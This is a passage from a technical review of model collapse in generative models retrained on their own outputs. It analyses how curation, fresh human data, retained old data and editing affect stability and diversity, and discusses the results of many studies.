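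Expanding the fraction in the formula as a series shows that the equilibrium is a mixture of fresh human data, human data that have been through one round of curation, human data that have been through two, and so on. Each round multiplies an item's contribution by (1 − h) · w(x)/Z, which is below 1 even for the best output. Items that people favoured in earlier rounds therefore fade out of the mixture, and new human data replace them.

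Fresh human data also make the loop less sensitive to tiny differences in reward. If people produce two outputs equally often and one has a reward 0.01 higher, that output no longer displaces the other completely. When K is very large, its share settles at 50.25 per cent if half the data are human, and at about 52 per cent if a tenth are.

### Whether the loop always settles

Zhao and colleagues prove that when h > 1 − 1/K, the loop has exactly one equilibrium and converges to it from any starting model. The limit on the KL divergence holds under the same condition but doesn't prove convergence, since a model could stay close to the human data and still wander or cycle. The convergence result also holds when curators' choices are partly random.

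The distance between two models here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outputs. If this distance is d, the models' outputs can be paired so that the two outputs in a pair differ with probability d. Two groups of K outputs paired this way differ with probability at most Kd. When the groups are identical, the curator can make the same choice from both, so the distance after curation is at most Kd. Mixing a share h of the same human data into both sides multiplies the distance by 1 − h.

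Each round thus multiplies the model's distance from equilibrium by at most K(1 − h). For K = 4 and h = 90 per cent, the factor is 0.4, and five rounds reduce the distance to at most about 1 per cent of its original value. At h = 80 per cent, the factor is 0.8, and the same reduction is guaranteed only after 21 rounds. The bound holds for any reward, however strong the curators' preferences, because its derivation does not involve the reward.

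Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens at finite K when h is 1 − 1/K or less. One can settle the question directly when the reward takes only two values, because the state of the loop is then a single number, the share of better outputs. The share after curation is an increasing, concave function of the share before it. So if the mix includes any human data, and that data contains both better and worse outputs, the loop has exactly one equilibrium and always approaches it. Rewards with many values are harder to analyze because the distribution of outputs can change in many directions at once.

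The case of very large K suggests that the finite-K condition is stricter than convergence requires. As K grows, 1 − 1/K approaches 100 per cent, so the condition appears to require almost entirely human data. Yet for the infinite-K update, Zhao and colleagues prove convergence for every h above zero, provided that rewards are bounded and the reference data give positive probability to outputs with the top reward. They list this mismatch as an open problem.

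They also note that their results apply to models that take prompts, separately for each prompt, so the training data need enough human examples for each one. A large human archive about other subjects would not satisfy this condition.

### A much stricter condition

Wei and colleagues have their own convergence condition for a fixed taste, and it requires far more human data. They let rewards range from −τ to τ, where τ is the sharpness of choice. At τ = 1, the best possible output has about 7.4 times the weight of the worst. The condition is

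(1 − h) · L < 1, where L = 2e^(2τ) · (2 + e^(2τ)).

At τ = 1, L is about 139, so Wei and colleagues' condition allows curated outputs to make up at most 0.7 per cent of the training set. Zhao and colleagues' condition allows almost 25 per cent for a choice among four outputs (K = 4), and it allows a larger share than Wei and colleagues' for every K up to 138. For larger K, Wei and colleagues' condition allows more, because L doesn't depend on K.

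L is an upper limit on how much one round of curation can increase the distance between two models. It is large because the proof adds up several worst cases that cannot all occur together. The proof first calculates a growth factor by giving one output the highest possible reward and all its rivals the lowest, then doubles that factor for no clear reason. Next, it estimates the effect of replacing the rivals, using the highest possible weights in the numerator of a fraction and the lowest in the denominator. It then adds the two effects as if they always acted in the same direction. The last line also omits a division by 2 that would have halved L.

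When τ = 0, the condition requires more human data than necessary. The curators then have no preferences, so with unlimited data, curation changes nothing, and any amount of human data would bring two models retrained this way closer together. But L is 6, so the condition still requires more than 83 per cent human data.

Even an exact value of L would give too strict a condition, because this kind of proof requires every round to bring every pair of models closer together, including models the loop never produces. In the example with weights 3 and 1 and very large K, curation almost triples small differences between models when the better output is very rare. Near the equilibrium for h = 50 per cent, it roughly halves them, and the human data halve them again. A loop can pass through a region where differences grow and still converge.

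Wei and colleagues describe their constants as worst-case and suggest using less human data in practice. Their CIFAR-10 experiments used τ = 5, which makes L about 970 million. With 90 per cent human data, the run exceeded the condition's limit by a factor of almost 100 million. The class proportions still stayed close to uniform for 20 rounds, whether the simulated curators initially favoured airplanes or cats.

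The outputs shifted gradually away from the human data as its share of the training data fell. The curators initially favoured airplanes, and their taste drifted slowly over 20 rounds. Frogs, horses, ships and trucks each made up 10 per cent of the human data. After the 20 rounds, each made up between 9.7 and 11.3 per cent of the outputs when 80 per cent of the training data was human, and between 5.9 and 7.7 per cent when half was. For a fixed taste, the equilibrium formula predicts about 8 and 5 per cent, so the network moved less than the idealised learner would. Each setting was run only once.

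### When a threshold does exist

The two-output table shows only a gradual trade-off between reward and faithfulness to the human data, but both outputs were common in those data. The result is different when people almost never produce the preferred output.

Suppose one human picture in a million is so good that a curator keeps it whenever it appears in a group of four. While the picture is rare, selection multiplies its share by 4, the maximum for K = 4. The next training set is a fraction h human data and 1 − h curated outputs, so each round multiplies the picture's share by 4(1 − h), not counting new human copies.

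- With 80 per cent human data, this multiplier is 0.8. The picture's share settles at four in a million.
- With 70 per cent, the multiplier is 1.2. The share keeps growing until the picture is no longer rare, and it settles at about 12 per cent.
- With 50 per cent, it settles at about 46 per cent.

The change comes at 75 per cent, the same threshold as in the KL theorem. Below that level, the picture's final share hardly depends on how rare it was in the human data, so choosing a rarer picture can make the KL divergence arbitrarily large. Therefore, when h is below 1 − 1/K, no upper limit on the divergence that depends only on h and K can hold for every taste and every data set. For a particular taste, the critical level can be much lower. If the rare picture has weight 3 and everything else has weight 1, its growth factor in groups of four is 2, and it gains a substantial share only when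 h is below 50 per cent.

As long as the human data include the favourite at some fixed frequency, its final share still changes continuously with h, though the change may be steep. The threshold becomes exact when the human data thin out to nothing at the top of the reward scale. For very large K, Zhao and colleagues' convergence theorem then requires h to be above

1 / (average of w_max/(w_max − w(x)) over the reference data),

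where w_max is the highest weight. If top-reward outputs have positive probability, the average is infinite and the minimum is zero, as before.

The same equation appears in a biological model by the mathematician John Kingman, in which selection favours fitter individuals and mutation replaces a fixed fraction of the population with random newcomers. Fitness corresponds to the weight e^r(x), and mutation to fresh human data. *Emergence of condensation in Kingman's model of selection and mutation* (2012) describes two phases. When mutation is strong enough, the population settles into a skewed version of the newcomers' fitness distribution. When it is too weak, a positive fraction of the population gathers ever closer to the maximum fitness, which is called condensation.

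Suppose the weights of human pictures run from 1 to 3, with a density that falls in a straight line to zero at 3. The average in the formula is then 3, so the threshold is one-third human data. Above the threshold, the loop produces more of the better pictures, but their weights remain smoothly spread. Below it, some of the outputs eventually concentrate toward the very top of the scale, 40 per cent of them at h = 20 per cent and 70 per cent at h = 10 per cent. The mean weight rises as h falls, without a jump at the threshold. The loop has a limiting distribution on both sides of the threshold, but below it the KL divergence from the model to the human data grows without limit.

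## How much human data a loop needs when nobody selects

When nobody selects among the outputs, fresh human data only need to offset drift and training errors, neither of which consistently pushes the model toward what curators like. Theorists' estimates of the amount needed range from one data point per round to nearly the whole training set. They study different loops and disagree about what counts as collapse.

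Bertrand, Bose and colleagues gave an early threshold in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on their own Data* (2024). They proved that retraining is stable if synthetic data make up less than a third of each training set (h above two-thirds). Turgeman and Tirer point out in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) that the proof is only local, meaning that the first model must already be close to the human data. Ferbach and colleagues later extended the theorem.

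With unlimited data and a perfect learner, any positive share h of human data is enough, because each round multiplies the model's distance from the human data by 1 − h. At h = 10 per cent, less than 1 per cent of the initial distance remains after 50 rounds. One third is therefore not a fundamental limit, and the difficulties come from finite samples and imperfect training.

### What happens to the old data

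How much human data a loop needs depends heavily on whether the developer keeps or discards old training data. Suppose the model is a bell curve and each round adds a large batch of n numbers. The first model estimates the mean from n human numbers, and the table below sets the average squared error of that estimate to 1.

If each batch replaces the previous one, every model has its predecessor's error plus a new sampling error of the same size, so the hundredth model's squared error is 100 times the first model's. If the developer keeps every batch, the k-th batch makes up 1/k of the pool and adds only 1/k² as much squared error as the first. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 times the first model's squared error.

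Fresh human data pull the estimate back toward the truth in both cases. Here h is the human share of each new batch.

| Old data | Human share of new data | Error of 10th model | 100th | 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 0% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Discarded | 10% | 4.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Kept | 0% | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |
| Kept | 10% | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

Keeping old data stops the error from growing without limit, but only fresh human data can bring it to zero. Even then, the error falls slowly. A developer who could identify the human numbers and use only those would have an error of about 0.01 by the thousandth model, one-fiftieth of the error in the last row.

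*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) argues for studying accumulation. It compares models trained only on their predecessor's output with models trained on the original data plus every generation of synthetic data, and finds that degradation stays bounded when data accumulate. IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, notes in its account of the work that real training sets grow, with Meta using 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama language model and 15 trillion for the third. For bell curves and linear regression, *Context Collapse* extends the theory from averages over many runs to almost every individual run.

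Keeping the original human data while adding synthetic data doesn't always prevent collapse. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) study maximum-likelihood models whose training sets gain synthetic data but no new human data. Under standard statistical assumptions, these models avoid collapse even as the human fraction of the training set approaches zero. But Barzilai and Shamir also construct models that violate some of the assumptions and collapse arbitrarily quickly, even with the original data still in the training set.

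### Fresh data in a language-model experiment

In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) tested several of these loops on a small language model with about 10.6 million parameters. They trained it from scratch on 10,000 logic expressions that evaluate to true, such as "not (True and False)", and ran the loops for 50 generations. They measured diversity as the number of edits needed to turn one generated expression into another, adjusted for length and averaged over all pairs.

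When each generation's output replaced the training set, diversity fell to zero by generation 39. When the researchers kept the old data and added 10,000 expressions per generation, the decline was much slower and depended on the share of fresh data. Diversity fell by about 36 per cent when none or 1 per cent of the data was fresh, by 22 per cent when a tenth was, and by 11 per cent when a quarter was. These figures come from one run per setting.

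Diversity is unlikely to reach zero when a quarter of every batch is fresh human data, although Briesch and colleagues conclude that fresh data slow the decline but can't stop it, and expect diversity to reach zero eventually in every setting. With a quarter of each batch fresh, at least a quarter of the pool is always human, so at least one random pair in sixteen consists of two human expressions. The training set therefore keeps at least a sixteenth of the human level of diversity, and a model that fits the training set would retain at least that much.

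### A human share that shrinks toward zero

Turgeman and Tirer give an exact criterion for bell curves in any number of dimensions. Their loop starts with some human data. Each later round adds a batch in which every point comes from people with probability hₜ and from the current model otherwise. The developer keeps all the data and can't tell human points from synthetic ones.

Let wₜ be the new batch's share of the whole pool. A fraction hₜ of the batch is human data centred on the true mean, and the rest is centred on the model's current estimate, so one round multiplies the inherited error by 1 − hₜwₜ. The product of these factors goes to zero exactly when the sum of hₜwₜ over all rounds is infinite. Turgeman and Tirer prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the mean, the covariance and the whole fitted distribution to converge to the truth.

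With batches of equal size, wₜ is roughly 1/t, so the sum behaves like the sum of hₜ/t. It is infinite for any constant human share above zero. It is also infinite if the share shrinks to zero slowly enough, as 1/ln(t + 2) does but 1/√t doesn't. After a million rounds, these shares are about 7 per cent and 0.1 per cent. In simulations of 100,000 rounds, the errors kept falling under the first schedule and levelled off under the second.

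Even when the estimate eventually converges, it can be too slow to be useful. If the human share h is constant and above one half, the squared error of the mean falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the size of the pool. This is the same rate as for purely human data, though the error is larger. If h is below one half, the squared error falls only as N^(−2h). Halving it then takes 32 times as much data when h is 10 per cent, and about 10^15 times as much when h is 1 per cent.

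Turgeman and Tirer also trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10. They started with 5,000 real images and added 5,000 images in each of eight rounds. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) of the ninth model and of a model trained on the same number of real images and nothing else. The first model scored 33.8.

| Human share of new images | Ninth model | Real images only |
|---|---|---|
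| 100% | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 75% | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 25% | above 27 | 13.8 |
| 0% | 39.7 | 33.8 |

Every loop with fresh images improved on the first model, as the theory predicts. But in the 25 per cent run, the pool contained 15,000 real images and 30,000 generated ones, and the generated images roughly doubled the distance. The loops with a large synthetic share also eventually stopped improving, which the theory doesn't predict. The researchers suspect that their simple training method and small model are the cause. They trained one model per setting and switched the 25 per cent run to a different training procedure from the fourth round, so the comparison between runs is approximate.

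### One human item per round

In *Lost in Retraining* (2025; published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026), Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi study exponential families, a class of simple models that includes the bell curve and the biased coin. Each round of training uses M outputs of the current model and m items from outside, then discards them all. Maximum-likelihood training ends in collapse when m is zero, but a single outside item per round can prevent this, even if M is very large.

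With outside data, the model's parameters never settle on one value, but in the long run the probability of each value θ is proportional to e^(−2mD), where D is the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model with parameters θ. Jangjoo and colleagues define collapse as the absence of such a long-run distribution. The formula doesn't contain M, the number of synthetic items, so M has no effect on how far the model differs from the human distribution.

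The café model shows how weak this guarantee is. If people order tea with probability π, the formula gives tea's share in the model a mean of π and a variance of π(1 − π)/(2m + 1). With π = 50 per cent and one human order per round (m = 1), tea's long-run share is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. Keeping the standard deviation to 1 percentage point takes about 1,250 human orders per round, regardless of how many synthetic orders are added.

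Rare outputs need far more human data. With one human order per round, a drink that people choose 10 per cent of the time would make up less than 1 per cent of the model's output nearly half the time. The most likely share for a rare output is zero unless 2mπ exceeds 1, where m is the number of human items per round and π is the output's frequency among them. A form with a frequency of one in a hundred thousand therefore needs more than 50,000 human items per round.

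King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reported that one outside data point prevents collapse "in all cases". According to the preprint, however, the effect depends on the model and the outside data. If the one outside order were always for tea, for instance, the café model would end up producing only tea. Jangjoo and colleagues also found that regularisation, which penalises extreme parameter values, can prevent collapse without outside data in some models but not others.

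### Training errors and sampling temperature

The results so far assume that the model fits its training data exactly. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, allow for training errors and require a minimum ratio μ of human to synthetic items in the data added each round, which corresponds to a human share of h = μ/(1 + μ). In their setup, the developer keeps all old data.

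They also include the sampling temperature T, a setting that developers use when generating outputs. It raises each output's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes, while a lower temperature makes common outputs more common. For a large amount of data, the model's distribution θ approximately follows the equation

dθ/dt = τ(θ) − θ + μ(θ₀ − θ) + ε,

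where τ(θ) is the distribution after the temperature adjustment, θ₀ is the human distribution and ε is the training error. The third term is the pull of the human data.

Marchi and colleagues measure distances between distributions with the Fisher-Rao metric, because Euclidean distance is misleading when there are many possible outputs. Two models that each spread their probability evenly over a different half of 50,000 outputs share no outputs, yet the Euclidean distance between them is only 0.009. The Fisher-Rao distance is π/2, its maximum.

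Their theorem guarantees that the model approaches a small region around an equilibrium if μ is large enough, but the required ratio is very high and depends on how frequent the rarest output is in the human data and at equilibrium. With n possible outputs, neither frequency can exceed 1/n, so the condition requires μ to be above 2n²/T. At T = 1, that means more than eight human items per synthetic item (h above 89 per cent) for two possible outputs and more than two million for a thousand. The paper contains no experiments.

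This condition is sufficient but far from necessary. At T = 1, τ(θ) equals θ and the first two terms cancel, so the model approaches the human distribution for any μ above zero, apart from training error. If the error in each probability is at most η, the model's long-run deviation is at most η/μ. An output with human frequency δ is therefore safe if μ is above η/δ. For an output that people produce once in 100,000 times and a training error of one in a million, h above 9 per cent is enough. The amount of human data the loop needs depends on the size of the training errors relative to the frequency of the rarest output worth keeping.

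When the sampling temperature T is below 1, an even split between two outputs that people produce equally often is stable only if the share of human data, h, is above 1 − T. At a temperature of 0.8, the threshold is 20 per cent. With only 10 per cent human data, the loop settles at about 88 to 12 in favour of whichever output happened to get ahead. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, also warn that sampling at low temperature removes rare items from the next training set.

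Briesch and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which probably contributed to the losses they measured. At that temperature, with a quarter of the training data coming from people, an output that people produce 60 per cent of the time would settle at about 74 per cent even with unlimited samples, so their experiment doesn't isolate drift.

### When a loop counts as collapsed

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports the most pessimistic result. It studies regression, in which a model learns to predict a number, and finds that as little as 1 per cent synthetic data can stop performance from improving as the training set grows. This seems to contradict Turgeman and Tirer, whose loop converges with 99 per cent synthetic data.

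The results differ because the synthetic data come from different sources. Suppose 1 per cent of a growing data set comes from a fixed model whose mean is wrong by one standard deviation. The average of the whole set is then wrong by 0.01 standard deviations, however large the set becomes. Beyond about 10,000 items, this error exceeds the sampling error, and more data hardly help. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, the model that supplies the synthetic data is retrained on the growing pool, so its error shrinks. The web already contains large amounts of text and images from models that no longer improve, which resembles the fixed source. But it also receives output from the better models that developers keep releasing, as in the loop.

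Studies also differ in what they count as failure. Shumailov and colleagues define collapse as the disappearance of the original distribution's tails. Jangjoo and colleagues count a loop as stable if its parameters have a long-run distribution, even one in which rare outputs are usually almost absent. Strong model collapse means the error stops falling, so a model can "collapse" in this sense while still being accurate and varied.

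The CIFAR-10 run with 25 per cent human data illustrates the disagreement. It didn't collapse relative to the first model, since its distance fell from 33.8 to about 27. But it did badly compared with a model trained only on the run's real images. Its improvement also stalled as the pool grew, somewhat as strong model collapse would predict.

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* that the usual measures miss what happens first in practice. Image quality and diversity decline quickly, while the variance of the outputs may take a very large number of rounds to vanish. They retrained diffusion models on their own CIFAR-10 images and measured how far each generated image was from its nearest neighbour in the training set. This distance shrank almost exponentially from round to round, until the models mostly copied their training images. The generated images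 gathered in many tight clusters, but the overall range they covered, and so their total variance, hardly changed. A loop could therefore pass a test based on the mean and covariance, like Turgeman and Tirer's, and still produce almost nothing new.

### Why selection needs more human data than drift

Without selection, the model's typical deviation depends on the number of human items per round, but with selection their share matters instead. For example, suppose a café loop discards old data and trains each round on a million orders, 1,000 of them human (h = 0.1 per cent). People order tea and coffee equally often. If nobody selects, tea's share stays around 50 per cent, with a typical deviation of about 1.1 percentage points. If curators give tea three times the weight of coffee and choose from very large groups, tea's share settles at 99.9 per cent. Even with a difference in reward of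 0.01, it settles at about 95 per cent.

A weak pull toward the human data is enough to contain drift, because drift has no preferred direction, but it is not enough to contain selection, which pushes the same way every round. Enlarging the batch without adding human items leaves the spread due to drift unchanged but lowers h, the human share of the batch, which gives the curators more influence. The difference between drift and selection is also why a loop without selection has no counterpart to the general guarantee for curated loops, which requires h above 1 − 1/K.

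Keeping old data also helps less when people select outputs than when nobody does, although Ferbach and colleagues expected it to stabilise a curated loop. In the example with weights 3 and 1, very large K and no fresh human data, tea takes 19 rounds to reach 90 per cent if each round's curated outputs join a pool of all earlier data, compared with two if the developer discards the old data. Tea's share still approaches 100 per cent, because the original human orders become an ever smaller part of the pool. If every batch includes a fixed share of human data, the loop reaches the same equilibrium whether the developer keeps the old data or discards it.

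## People edit drafts instead of choosing among them

Editors can restore outputs that the model no longer produces, which selection can't do. For example, if the model no longer generates café orders for gooseberry cordial, an editor can cross out "tea" and write "gooseberry cordial". Editing therefore adds human information to the training data, as fresh human data do. But editors start from the model's draft, and whatever they leave unchanged also goes into the next training set.

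### How much variety light edits preserve

The following example is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose each output is a number, such as the grams of sugar in a drink recipe. The model's draft has x grams, and the editor would have used y grams without seeing the draft. The editor moves the amount part of the way toward y, to (1 − e)x + e·y, where e is the strength of the edit. If x is 10, y is 20 and e is 0.2, the edited recipe has 12 grams.

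Assume that y is independent of the draft and has variance s², that people edit every draft, and that the loop has no other human data, unlimited samples and a perfect learner. If the model's outputs have variance V, the edited ones have variance (1 − e)²V + e²s². At equilibrium this equals V, which gives

V = s² · e/(2 − e).

Edits of strength 0.2 therefore eventually leave 11 per cent of the human variance. A loop that starts from human data keeps 68 per cent of that variance after one round, 21 per cent after five and 12 per cent after ten.

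Suppose that editors replace 20 per cent of the drafts with their own recipes and leave the rest alone. Once the model's average matches the human one, the next variance is 0.8V + 0.2s², where V is the model's current variance and s² is the human variance. This equals V only when V is s², so the loop recovers all the human variance. Editors who blend also contribute a fifth of the material, but blending pulls unusual recipes toward the middle, which replacement does not do.

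The final variance depends on how strong each edit is, not on how many drafts people edit. If they edit only one draft in ten, at strength 0.2, the variance still falls to 11 per cent, but it takes about twelve times as long.

Fresh human data help. The table shows the final variance, as a percentage of the human variance, when a share h of each training set is fresh human data and the rest is edited drafts. The loop starts from human data.

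| Strength of edit | h = 0% | h = 10% | h = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no editing) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 32% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 42% | 71% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 70% | 84% |
| 1 (full replacement) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In this idealised loop, light editing leaves less variety than no editing. Without drift, only blending reduces the variance.

The least realistic assumption is that y, what the person would have written, is independent of the draft x. People usually describe what they want before the model writes anything, so the draft already resembles y. If the correlation between x and y is 0.5 in every round, edits of strength 0.2 leave 39 per cent of the variance, compared with 11 per cent when x and y are independent. With perfect correlation, the edits restore all of it.

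The result also changes if editors only fix errors. Suppose they accept any recipe with 5 to 25 grams of sugar and change the amount in the others to the nearest limit. After one round every draft is acceptable, so the editing stops, and nothing pulls the model toward the recipes people would have written. With finite samples, drift then continues as if there were no editors. Fixing errors restores variety only when the error is a loss of variety. For example, if a customer who wanted cordial gets a draft order for tea, the customer has to replace the draft, which puts cordial back in the data.

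### A physics simulator as the editor

The main theoretical result on editing comes from Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*. They use a program as the editor because they consider it impractical to correct a model's mistakes by hand in datasets as large as those developers use. The program repairs bad outputs instead of discarding them, as a verifier would.

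In the theory, correction changes the model's distribution p into

(p + γp*) / (1 + γ),

where p* is the closest the model could come to the human distribution and γ is the strength of the correction. At γ = 0 nothing changes. At γ = 1, half of the corrected data come from p*. This is a mixture, so it corresponds to replacing some drafts outright and not to blending each one. A γ of 0.25 matches the editors who rewrote 20 per cent of the recipes.

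Each round trains on the original human data plus λ corrected outputs per human item, so h = 1/(1 + λ). The stability theorem extends the one by Bertrand and colleagues and, like theirs, is only local. If the model can represent the human distribution exactly, the condition is

λ < (1 + γ)/(2 + γ).

Without correction, the minimum share of human data is two-thirds, the same threshold as Bertrand and colleagues'. It falls to 60 per cent at γ = 1 and approaches 50 per cent as the correction becomes perfect. When the condition holds, the theorem guarantees that each round multiplies the model's distance from the best parameters by at most λ/((1 − λ)(1 + γ)), apart from errors due to finite data and imperfect training. With λ = 0.4, five rounds reduce the distance to at most 13 per cent of its initial value if there is no correction, and to at most 0.4 per cent if γ = 1. Gillman and colleagues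 therefore describe corrected loops as exponentially more stable.

The condition is stricter than necessary because the proof replaces an exact factor with a looser bound. Near the optimum, for a model that can represent the human distribution, the exact factor is (1 − h)/(1 + γ), which is below 1 for any positive share of human data. The larger problem is that the corrector has to sample from p*, the distribution the loop is trying to learn.

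In the practical test, a diffusion model received a description of a human movement, such as "get down on all fours and crawl across the floor", and generated a sequence of skeleton poses. Its errors included feet that slid, floated or sank into the ground. The corrector was an existing program that makes a simulated body imitate each motion as closely as physics allows. Gillman and colleagues compared 50 more rounds of training on recorded human motions alone, on recordings plus raw generated motions, and on recordings plus corrected generated motions.

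The hardest setting had only 64 recordings and added 64 generated motions in each round. Without correction, realism and diversity scores drifted away from those of real motion, and the model stopped improving at following its prompts. With correction, the run stayed stable and ended close to the run that used recordings alone, so the generated motions did no harm but added little beyond the recordings. With 2,794 recordings and a quarter as many generated motions, the uncorrected loop degraded less, though its realism score still fluctuated more.

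The experiment used equal numbers of generated motions and recordings, so h was 50 per cent, and the 64 recordings were the same in every round. *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) summarises the result as avoiding collapse at 100 per cent synthetic data, but that figure is the ratio of generated motions to recordings. The experiment doesn't show that correction can replace human data.

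Gillman and colleagues also tried a cruder corrector on handwritten digits. It replaced each generated digit with the nearest of 16 average images of that digit, computed from the real data. After 50 rounds with 1.5 generated images per real one, the digits were still legible, whereas many from the uncorrected loop were not. But the corrected images included at most 160 different pictures, so any further variety in the training set had to come from the real images. This corrector and the physics simulator both adjust outputs individually, and the theorem covers such a method only if the corrected outputs together follow the mixture formula.

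### A model that edits human text

In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reverse the roles by having a program edit drafts that people wrote. Their method, ToEdit, uses the language model Llama-3-8B to calculate how probable each token of a human text is, given the tokens before it. If the probability is at least 99 per cent, ToEdit draws a new token from the model's eight most likely candidates. It leaves all other tokens unchanged, which preserves rare wording.

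The edits are very light. In one dataset of instructions, 12.5 per cent of the 4.67 million tokens were above the threshold. For each of these tokens, sampling from the model's probabilities returns the original at least 99 times in 100, so it would change at most about one token in 800 in the dataset.

The paper's theorem is about linear regression, where a model learns to predict a number, called a label, from d features. It has T examples, and their labels contain random noise with variance σ². The first model's expected error is σ²d/(T − d − 1). If each round replaces every label with the current model's prediction plus new noise, the error after n rounds is n times as large. In the editing version, each round replaces only some of the labels. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the error then never exceeds

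2σ²d/(T − d − 1),

or twice the first model's error, however many rounds there are.

The proof assumes that no label is replaced twice. Each label can then pick up new noise only once, and editing has to stop when none of the original labels are left.

Even under this assumption, the factor of two is too low. One step of the proof treats the model's prediction for an example as if it exactly reproduced the noise in the original label. In a large dataset, replacing half the labels in one round and the other half in the next makes the error about 2.7 times the first model's. Replacing them in many small batches makes it about 4.4 times the first model's. The error still stays bounded, so the main conclusion holds with a larger constant.

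However, real text doesn't satisfy the assumption. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the editing, the share of tokens above the threshold fell from 12.5 per cent to 11.8 and then 11.1. If it kept falling at this rate, the total number of edits would be about twice the number of tokens in the dataset, so the method would have to edit many tokens more than once.

Most of the experiments edited a dataset only once and measured scores on standard tests. Using edited text to train a billion-parameter model from scratch raised its average score from 32.75 to 33.11. When an existing model of that size was trained further on biomedical text, it scored 40.89 with edited text and 38.83 with the original. In the only experiment that repeated the editing, the average rose from 69.01 to 69.26 after one round and 69.39 after two. These results suggest that light editing does no harm and may help, but two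 rounds are too few to test long-run stability, and test scores don't measure diversity.

The paper also shows why starting from human text helps. Llama-3-8B's perplexity ranged from near zero to over 100 on human documents, but only reached about 14 on documents another model wrote from scratch. ToEdit keeps the unusual documents because it leaves almost every word as the human author wrote it.

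### Loops with human editors

We found no experiment in which people edit a model's drafts, a developer retrains the model on the results, and the cycle repeats. Developers do have the data to run one. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) notes that the usage logs of coding and writing assistants contain users' edits, and studies how to train on them. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) examines clinicians' edits to drafts of medical documents and warns against treating every edit as a correct answer. It also notes that an earlier study of repeated edits, by Gao and colleagues (2024), used only simulated edits.

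The closest theory is in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023). In its model, each user wants a particular output and decides how much effort to put into detailed instructions or manual edits to get it. The AI system combines the information this provides with information about the whole population. Users with common preferences accept the default output, those with less common preferences put in more effort, and those with the most unusual preferences do the work themselves. The middle group ends up furthest from what they wanted.

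The outputs therefore vary less than the users' preferences, even though the system makes no errors and nobody's taste changes. The next system, trained on these outputs, is harder to steer toward unusual requests, so more users settle for the default. Castro and colleagues call this a homogenization death spiral. They prove that if everyone must use the system and preferences lie within fixed limits, all outputs become identical after a finite number of rounds. If preferences have no limits but a finite variance, the outputs never become identical in a finite number of rounds, though their variance may still approach zero.

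If users can opt out, the variance stays above some positive minimum. In simulations, diversity then moved in cycles. It fell until enough people with unusual preferences stopped using the system, and recovered when their independent work entered the training data. Mixing in human data also helped, most when it came from people with distinctive preferences. This agrees with the recipe example, where work people do from scratch preserves far more variety than small adjustments to drafts.

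Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, studied real people revising a model's stories, but did not retrain the model. Each story went through planning, writing and two rounds of review and revision. Human raters judged stories written entirely by AI to be more creative than those written entirely by people, but the AI stories were more alike. When people revised the stories and AI did every other step, the stories became more diverse but less creative. When people wrote only the plan, the stories also became more diverse, and they stayed as creative as those written entirely by AI. People added much less diversity when they wrote the draft from an AI plan or only reviewed drafts.

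Human revision can therefore add variety, as the theory assumes. But the revisers were trying to make each story as creative as possible, and someone checking a routine email would probably change much less. Human planning also succeeded, which suggests that the stage at which people contribute may matter as much as how much they write.

### How drafts change what people write

People may also write differently after seeing the model's draft. Their edits would then carry less independent information than in the recipe example.

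An early experiment found little sign of this. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, had 38 writers produce 300 short essays, a third without help, a third with GPT-3 and a third with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned on human feedback. The writers could request five continuations at a time, then accept and edit one or ignore them all. They accepted one about 70 per cent of the time, and each model supplied roughly a third of the characters in the essays it helped with.

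Essays written with InstructGPT were more similar to one another than essays written without a model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity of their main points was 0.166, compared with 0.154 for unaided essays. GPT-3 had no statistically significant effect, although writers used it just as much. The difference came from the text that InstructGPT supplied, since the sentences people wrote themselves were as diverse as in unaided essays. Training on human preferences had already made InstructGPT's output less varied, and writers brought that uniformity into their essays by keeping passages of it.

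Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found larger effects with a newer model. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. About half of these wrote most of their essay themselves or didn't use the model for writing at all, and their essays resembled those of the control group. Heavy users' essays were very similar to each other and different from the rest, and the share that took no side was 69 per cent higher than in the control group. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the control group was with theirs.

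Access to the model was random, but participants chose how much to use it. Heavy users may therefore differ from light users partly because of who chooses to rely on the model, such as people with weaker opinions on the topic.

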